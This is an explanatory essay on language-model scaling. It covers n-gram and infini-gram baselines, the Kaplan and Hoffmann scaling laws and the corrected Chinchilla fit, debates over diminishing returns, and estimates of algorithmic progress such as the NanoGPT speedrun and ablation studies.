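Later work supports this order of learning. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier runs of a small GPT-2 model that first followed single-word frequencies and then longer n-grams, and reports consistent phases across different kinds of model. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason, based on a simplified task in which a transformer must learn the n-gram pattern of its input text. In that task, the gradient is close to zero at solutions that use shorter n-grams, so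 training can slow down there before the model learns a longer pattern.

Strong transformers' predictions eventually differ so much from those based on simple counts that the models become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the networks whose predictions were closest to n-gram probabilities matched eye-tracking data best.

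### Counting sequences of any length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on sequence length. Its model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt, say the last 15, that occurs anywhere in its training text, and predicts the next token from what followed that run there.

A table of all such sequences would be too large to store, so Liu and colleagues built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and looking up a count takes about 20 milliseconds.

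"Infini-gram" indexed 5 trillion tokens. Indexing 1.4 trillion of them took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. Even if each core performed 10 billion operations per second, that is about 2 × 10^17 operations. By the 6ND rule, training a network with 7 billion parameters on the same 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 200,000 times as much.

With a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, the model correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model using the same data. Documents that overlapped heavily with the test text had been removed from the index. Accuracy rose above 75% when at least the last 15 tokens of the prompt had a match in the index. It was also 75% when the matching text was always followed by the same token, which was the case for more than half of all tokens.

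Like the toy model, this one gives many words a probability of zero, so on its own it would have infinite perplexity. Liu and colleagues instead mixed its probabilities with those of a neural model.

| Neural model | Perplexity alone | With counts from 1.8 trillion tokens | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 5.43 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
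| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 4.65 | 3.95 | 0.24 |

With the counts added, the smallest model almost exactly matched the largest model alone, which has ten times as many parameters. (These figures are per token, so they can't be compared with the per-word figures above.) But when Jozefowicz and colleagues added a 5-gram model to ten LSTMs, the perplexity fell only from 26.1 to 25.1. Their counts came from the LSTMs' training text, while the infini-gram index can supply long exact passages that the neural model never learned or didn't retain. Some of the infini-gram gain may also come from passages shared between documents, since removing heavily overlapping documents doesn't remove every shared passage.

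Although the combined model had better perplexity, Liu and colleagues found in early tests that it could be worse at generating text, because the counts sometimes produced a completely irrelevant word and the rest of the text then went wrong. A model can make occasional bad predictions and still have a low average loss, but when it generates text, each word becomes part of the context for the next.

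### What the remaining bits contain

Some of the remaining bits come from references to earlier text. A pronoun may refer to a person named a page earlier, and a 5-gram model has no access to that name. On the Penn Treebank, which keeps sentences in order, clearing an LSTM's memory at the start of each sentence raised its perplexity from 84 to 95. Access to earlier sentences therefore reduced the LSTM's loss by about 0.18 bits per word.

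Other bits depend on facts. The infini-gram model was good at finishing a name that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr", but poor at choosing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing something about the person or place. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that the LSTM's advantage over the 5-gram model was largest on rare words, which include many names and technical terms.

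Reasoning matters at only a few points in most texts, such as the result of a calculation or the conclusion of an argument. Suppose a 200-word passage contains one sum, and the n-gram model gives the correct result a probability of 0.1% while a better model gives it 99%. The better model saves about 10 bits on that word, but only 0.05 bits per word over the whole passage. That is half of what the Kneser–Ney model gained from using eight-word sequences instead of five-word ones, even though the n-gram model would get the sum wrong nearly every time.

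A 5-gram model can't answer questions in general, however much text it has counted. If a prompt ends with "the correct answer is", the model uses only those four words, so it gives the same probabilities for the next word whatever the question was. The infini-gram model can use the question only if the same wording appears in its index. With a new question, it shortens the context until it finds a match, and may discard the question.

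## How much compute does a lower loss cost in language modelling?

Counting words takes little compute and achieves most of an early network's improvement, so nearly all the compute in language modelling goes into lowering the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula gives a factor of about 90, which a later correction lowers to about 50, but these factors are for halving only the part of the loss above an irreducible minimum. For today's large models, Hoffmann's formula predicts less improvement from extra compute than Kaplan's, despite its smaller factor.

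### Halving the total loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Their parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. For each compute budget, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss, which was usually a large model stopped well before it had finished improving. The lowest losses lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes:

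loss = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.05, with C in FLOP.

Halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. Before Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for batch size, the exponent was 0.057, which would make the factor about 190,000.

The line can't continue forever, because it has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues also found that it would eventually contradict another of their results, that the amount of training text limits how low the loss can go. Their recipe for using compute efficiently adds new text slowly, so the line would cross that limit at roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, though the compute could be off by a factor of ten either way. They guessed that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss, and suggested that the distance above such a floor would be a more meaningful measure. The largest training runs now use over a hundred times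 that much compute, so by this reasoning the straight line should already have ended.

### Halving the part above the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, their formula (a floor, a size penalty and a data penalty) is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

Halving the size penalty takes 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the data penalty takes 11.9 times as many tokens (2^(1/0.28)). Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both penalties takes about 91 times as much compute (7.7 × 11.9).

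The general exponent comes from finding the best split between parameters and tokens:

1. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C / (6N) tokens. The reducible loss is then A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β.
2. A larger model has a smaller size penalty but a larger data penalty, because fewer tokens fit in the budget. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.
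3. The two penalties therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget, which requires N to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Putting these back into the formula makes both penalties fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With a constant K, the result is

loss = E + K × C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

For α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.154, which is smaller than either because the extra compute has to cover both more parameters and more text.

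### The corrected fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their best fit was

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366.

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two faults in the analysis by Hoffmann et al. The original paper had rounded β, the exponent on training data, from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The early stop also explains why their stated uncertainty was so small that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

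*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a small neural network to the same runs without assuming the formula. The compute factors below follow from the exponents.

| Fit | Floor, in nats | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 times |
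| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Neural network | not stated | 0.16 | 76 times |

Changing both exponents in the corrected fit by one standard error moves its factor to about 40 or about 61.

The corrected fit has a larger exponent, but it also has a higher floor, which leaves less room for the loss to fall. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.80 and the corrected fit predicts 1.89. Because 1.80 is below the corrected fit's floor, no amount of compute could reach that loss if the corrected fit is right.

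### Why the two factors don't conflict

The corrected fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which 1.82 is the floor. The remaining 0.16 is 8% of the total. Halving this remainder takes 49 times the compute and lowers the total loss by 4%. Under this fit, no amount of compute could halve the total loss, because the result, 0.99, would be below the floor.

| Fall in total loss from Chinchilla's level | Compute by Kaplan's law | Compute by the corrected fit |
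|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 4% | 2.3 times | about 50 times |
| 10% | 8 times | impossible |

So Kaplan's law, with its factor of a million, is much the more optimistic of the two at this level.

Power laws with and without a floor can describe the same models over a limited range. On logarithmic axes, a power law with a floor is a curve, and its slope at any point is the compute exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. At a total loss of 2.5, that share is 27% in the corrected fit and the slope is 0.049, almost exactly Kaplan's exponent. At Chinchilla's loss, the slope is only 0.014. The close match at 2.5 is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and tokens.

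Still, exponents near 0.05 are common in fits without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted plain power laws to curves read off two published graphs and got 0.048 and 0.052. Leaving out the floor also affects exponents for model size. For six Pythia models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that this changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and increased the fit's squared error almost tenfold.

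### How large should the model be?

The two teams also disagreed on how to use more compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2.

Kaplan's advice seems odd given his team's exponents, which are larger for data (0.095) than for parameters (0.076). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it can make up for having less text.

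Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but used roughly the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. By the corrected fit, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 nats to its loss and its limited data added 0.13, while for Chinchilla each added about 0.08. A smaller model trained on more data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

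Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, caused the disagreement. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by starting from Kaplan's set-up and changing one thing at a time. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent.

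| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with other settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

Lowering the learning rate made little difference, and the final set-up matched Hoffmann's result without it. The last layer mattered because it accounts for most of the compute in the smallest models but only about a tenth in the largest ones tested. Kaplan's warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models had to train on more text than they otherwise needed to finish it. This made the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it really does.

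*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It generated artificial results from Hoffmann's formula, using only model sizes in Kaplan's range and leaving out the embeddings. The resulting exponent was close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team reported after adjusting for batch size. Much of the disagreement therefore came from applying a pattern that holds only for small models to large ones.

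Getting the model size somewhat wrong increases the compute needed only modestly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

### The 20th power of accuracy

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these laws are much less impressive than their reputation suggests. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under Kaplan's laws, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. In computer science, when the resources a problem needs grow as a power of its size, that power is rarely above three. Ord adds that Kaplan's graphs make the returns look better than they are, because each has logarithmic axes stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner.

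He concludes that the laws show "poor but predictable scaling", though not that scaling was a mistake. Developers had a lot of room to increase their spending, and he thinks the practical benefits may grow much faster than accuracy does.

Ord's arithmetic is correct, but his exponent of 20 depends on how he defines accuracy. By his figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under Kaplan's law, a 70-fold increase cuts the total loss by 19%, which raises accuracy in Ord's sense by 24%. Under the corrected Hoffmann fit, it cuts the reducible loss by 53%. If accuracy were defined as one divided by the reducible loss, it would more than double, and the compute required would grow as the 5.6th power of accuracy. Neither definition directly measures what a model can do, so neither exponent is enough to judge whether the extra compute is worthwhile.

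The floor matters even more for Ord's claim that Hoffmann's results look worse than Kaplan's. He notes that Hoffmann's curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, so the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of accuracy. Any floor would produce this bend. With a floor of 1.82, one divided by the loss cannot exceed 0.55, and Chinchilla is already at 0.51. The compute needed to approach that limit grows without bound, even if the reducible loss follows a power law.

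Porian and colleagues also saw some curvature, but the losses of their tuned models were fairly consistent with a power law plus a floor, so the bend is weak evidence that returns are getting worse. The fit isn't strong evidence against worsening returns either, because researchers estimate the floor from the same runs, and an adjustable constant can straighten many kinds of curve.

Ord also holds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed without changing the exponent, which is a separate question.

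### What "diminishing returns" should mean

Two months before Ord's essay, the writer Gwern took a different view in comments on *The importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib blog post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had quoted a news report that OpenAI's next model had fallen short of expectations, and took it as a sign of diminishing returns. Gwern replied that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured this and used the measurements to plan their models. It would be news, Gwern argued, if a model did worse than the power law predicted. Gwern later summarized this definition in one sentence in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*.

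In the comments, Gwern listed several things that such a report could mean:

- Training had gone wrong.
- The model had trained normally but predicted text less well than expected.
- The increase in compute had been too small to make an obvious difference.
- The model predicted text as well as expected, but its benchmark scores hadn't risen.
- The benchmark scores had risen, but users didn't find the model more useful.

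Only a shortfall in predicting text, after a run without technical faults, would count against the loss law itself.

Ord and Gwern agree that each further reduction in loss requires multiplying compute by a large factor. Ord compares the gain with the resources used, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model. Gwern compares it with the forecast, which better tests whether scaling still works as expected, although a model that matches the forecast perfectly can still be a poor investment.

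*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes diminishing returns as a growing need for energy, time and hardware. With the corrected exponent, each halving of the reducible loss requires 5.6 doublings of compute. The extra compute can come from larger budgets or from getting more computation out of the same energy and equipment, but if efficiency stops improving, all of it has to come from larger budgets.

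### Newer forms of the law

Even the corrected formula has weaknesses. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted it and other methods to 80% of Hoffmann's runs and tested their predictions on the other 20%. The formula's squared error was nearly twice that of a neural network or a kernel method. The data exponent, which is a constant in the formula, also varied with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

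The exponents also depend on the text. A small transformer trained on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before had average exponents of 0.98 for model size and 0.55 for data. By the derivation above, halving its reducible loss would take about seven times the compute, compared with about 26 times for a similar transformer trained on real text with slightly different settings. Patterns between neighbouring words therefore seem to take much less compute to learn than the rest of language.

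Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, changed how the two penalties combine. In Hoffmann's formula, the benefit of extra text is the same whatever the size of the model. Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together helps more than the separate effects would suggest, so they added an exponent k:

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

Setting k to 1 gives Hoffmann's formula. With the best split between parameters and text, the reducible loss under the new formula is still a power law in compute, but the estimated exponent changes to kαβ/(α+β).

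The two formulas differ most when a model is very large or very small for the amount of text it is trained on. Videau and colleagues fitted both to two collections of training runs, then predicted runs with larger models and more text than any in the fit. In their own collection, switching formulas reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%, though only three runs were that large. In the other collection, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the largest scales, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differs between the two formulas by a factor of about 100.

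At Chinchilla's level, an error of 5% in the total loss would be about 0.1 nats, nearly two-thirds of the reducible loss. Even an error of 0.7% would correspond to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how this uncertainty grows as a forecast extends further beyond the runs used to fit it. Having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty, because a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the same runs about as well as a lower floor with a gentler slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that those based on small models were unreliable. Small runs use less compute, but the floor affects them least, so they give little information about its value.

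### When the text runs out

All these factors hold only if the supply of text grows along with compute. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss takes about 510 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens under the corrected fit. Halving it again takes 3.8 trillion parameters and 62 trillion tokens. If the text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 1.89, because the penalty for limited data would remain.

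*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. Developers can train on the same text several times, but only up to a point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied this limit with only 200 million tokens of text and no restriction on compute. Repeating the text lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model at first, but too many repetitions made it overfit and raised the loss. Larger models helped little, even with the number of repetitions and the learning rate tuned for each size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

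The loss eventually rises if a model repeats its text too many times, which is a problem for any formula in which more compute always lowers the loss. In an earlier law for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues, each repetition helps less than the one before, but the law doesn't describe this rise. They acknowledged the omission and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. The 200-million-token experiments are too small to show how often a large model can reuse its text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can't show this either, because they fitted it to runs of less than one full pass through the data.

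## How far have better algorithms cut the compute needed?

Scaling laws like Kaplan's and Hoffmann's describe what extra compute achieves with a fixed method, but methods improve too. This improvement is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to rise to match a newer one. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs 10^19, the gain at that loss is ten. Estimates of how fast the gain grows range from about 1.2 times a year to about six times a year. Much of the disagreement arises because some gains are larger for larger training runs, so the estimate depends on the loss at which the methods are compared.

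### Running the old methods again

The most direct approach is to train old and new networks to the same score and count the operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this with public copies of ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2019. The target was AlexNet's score: the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the images and each pass took half as many FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

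The 44-fold gain depends on small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, but hardly changed their final accuracy.

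The choice of target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure probably covers only a short period, since few networks had reached 88%. Even so, a single target can't give the rate of progress for the whole field.

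### Regression over published models

Retraining hundreds of old language models would take a great deal of compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected 231 published models with known sizes, amounts of training text and scores on Wikipedia or newspaper text. They started from Hoffmann's formula and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the publication date:

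loss = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β,

where t is the number of years since a reference date. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size with the same amount of text, the fit attributes the difference to the growth rates g and h. Effective compute then grows at the rate g + h.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending a rate of about this size over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of around 22,000-fold. They call this a naive extrapolation and point out that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears in their data. The interval also allows a very wide range of gains. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold.

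Selection can also bias these estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the regression treats all models published at the same time as equally well designed. But some developers have better algorithms than others, and they choose how much data to use partly on that basis. Progress looks slower than it was if developers with better algorithms use more data, because the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, and faster if their algorithms let them use less.

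The data exponents suggest the second case. Experiments that held the algorithm fixed gave a β of about 0.37, while the regression gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the time trend divided by this exponent, so if the regression's exponent is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and lists other possible reasons for the gap.

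A correction that large is hard to believe. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a roughly threefold one, and direct experiments on tiny models have found larger gains than that. The regression's formula also has no floor, which by itself lowers the exponents. Leaving out the floor would lower the time trend too, so the ratio could stay about the same. Ho and colleagues found that adding a floor made little difference to the halving time.

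Whitfill also simulated the problem using the real dates and data sizes. A true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better algorithms were paired with more data, and as 93% when they were paired with less (with a correlation of 0.5 in each case). The size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ, but it can clearly be large in either direction.

### From loss to benchmark scores

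Newer estimates use benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They then estimated progress in three steps:

1. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the training recipe stays the same while the compute varies. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the ability score by 0.168.
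2. They subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of leading models. What was left rose by 0.297 a year.
3. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6. A given ability therefore needed about six times less training compute each year.

This estimate relies heavily on twelve Llama models, four from each generation. The first generation alone gives a gain of 5 times a year, the second 4 times and the third 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50 times. The calculation also assumes that a given increase in compute raises ability by the same amount at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

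A sixfold gain in ability isn't directly comparable with an improvement in loss. Benchmark scores also reflect training after pretraining and, in models that reason at length, extra compute used while answering. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found much less movement on some tasks. It used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checked these limits against later models. The estimates stayed accurate on four of six benchmarks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If the compute needed for every ability fell sixfold each year, the limits should have risen on all six benchmarks, except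 where scores were already close to the maximum.

### Better text or better networks?

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of the text from that of the training recipe by training models on different combinations of the two. They used one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection from broader web scrapes with more elaborate filtering.

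The comparison used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't fairly compare models trained on different texts. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and six years of better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If their compute factors multiply, the combined factor is about 44, or 1.9 times a year.

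The advantage of better text may shrink in larger models. Poor text does more harm to small models because it takes up their limited capacity. A large model can learn from more varied material, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on it many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which argues that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. Patel and Han also point out that much work on network design aims to make very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. Small runs have few of these problems, so the experiment couldn't measure that benefit.

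The tests may also favour newer text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post from the team behind a set of experiments described below, notes that Andrej Karpathy's small replication of GPT-2 matched the original on a sentence-completion test with about a tenth as many training tokens. But Karpathy's text may have been closer to that test, and the original probably went through its text many times. The team guesses that better text quality at a fixed quantity was worth only a factor of 2 to 4. Some of the apparent gain from better text may therefore come from having more of it or using it better.

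### The NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem of changing text. It is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives a later count of 82 records and a factor of 33.

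A factor of 31 in 22 months is about 6.5 a year, which is faster than contestants discovered new improvements. Nearly all of the first 20 records used or adapted existing techniques, so contestants were catching up with research published since GPT-2. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted ideas and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest.

Spreading the improvement over the years since GPT-2 came out in 2019 gives a more realistic rate. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, with the text and model size held fixed. The post found similar gains in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, though the gains were slightly larger in the small model. Some of the tricks may work only at one size.

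Total training time has fallen much further than FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. METR traces a figure of 707 to an analysis by Whitfill that holds the hardware fixed but includes software that gets more operations per second out of it. Another analysis, by Hans Gundlach, finds that cost fell by a factor of only about 75. Both analyses find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, so they disagree only about savings other than FLOP.

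Finding the improvements also takes human work. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. According to The Decoder, both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. A factor of 33 is about 350 successive gains of 1%, which at that rate would have taken about 5,600 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. The early records probably took fewer hours per 1% gain.

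### Small improvements that don't multiply

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

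| Modern choice | Compared with | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs | Rescaling after the layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Marking token positions by rotating the numbers | Adding sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU as the non-linear function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older ones | under 1.05 |

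None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, without changing the optimizer, and measured a total gain of 1.33×, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55×. The modern transformer's gain over an LSTM was 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×.

They suggest that parts of a design depend on one another. Putting an old part into a modern network can do more harm than using it in the old network it was designed for, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates the value of each. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however, because the 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many runs, and using individual training curves instead gives 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

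Other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. By these estimates, using a mixture of experts, a network made of many sub-networks of which only a few run for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2. Better text cuts it by a factor of up to 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

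### The transformer's growing lead

Gains that grow with compute could account for much of the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The gap widens because the transformer's fitted exponent is larger, at 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

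By the same exponents, if a transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must rise by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to keep matching its performance. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore rises by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, even with no new invention.

Changes in how developers divide compute between parameters and text can have a similar effect. Under Kaplan's advice, text grows only as compute to the power 0.27. With Hoffmann's published constants, the data penalty then falls as compute to the power −0.076, about half as steeply as the reducible loss falls with the best division. Switching to Hoffmann's advice makes little difference in runs of the size Kaplan studied. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model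 in 2023. Their formula implies a factor of more than 30 at 10^25 FLOP, though few developers would have followed Kaplan's advice at that scale.

At the 2023 level, their full reconstruction has three parts:

- A factor of 352 comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's advice.
- A factor of 3.7 comes from switching to Hoffmann's advice.
- A factor of 2.6 comes from everything else they included, mainly the mixture of experts.

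Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, still 6.5 times less than 22,000. Measured by logarithms, the first two supply 88% of the total.

In the regression by Ho and colleagues, the transformer plays a far smaller role. Its estimated gain over older networks is 6.6-fold for a run of 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold for one of 10^25. The version used for that estimate has the same exponents for all kinds of network, so the gain can hardly grow with compute. The transformer's later improvement over the LSTM would then be counted mostly as general progress over time.

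### How far the extrapolation goes

These results all come from very small models. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates the fitted lines to roughly 65,000 times that compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 80, while the original GPT-2 copy in the speedrun had to get down to 27.

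Small errors in the exponents therefore have large effects. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers the total from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860, which is more than the original 22,000. If the intercept is held fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also changes the losses at compute levels where they were measured.

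A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that more tuning might improve theirs. They backpropagated through only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from up to 128. But 128 tokens is still a short context, and longer ones tend to favour transformers.

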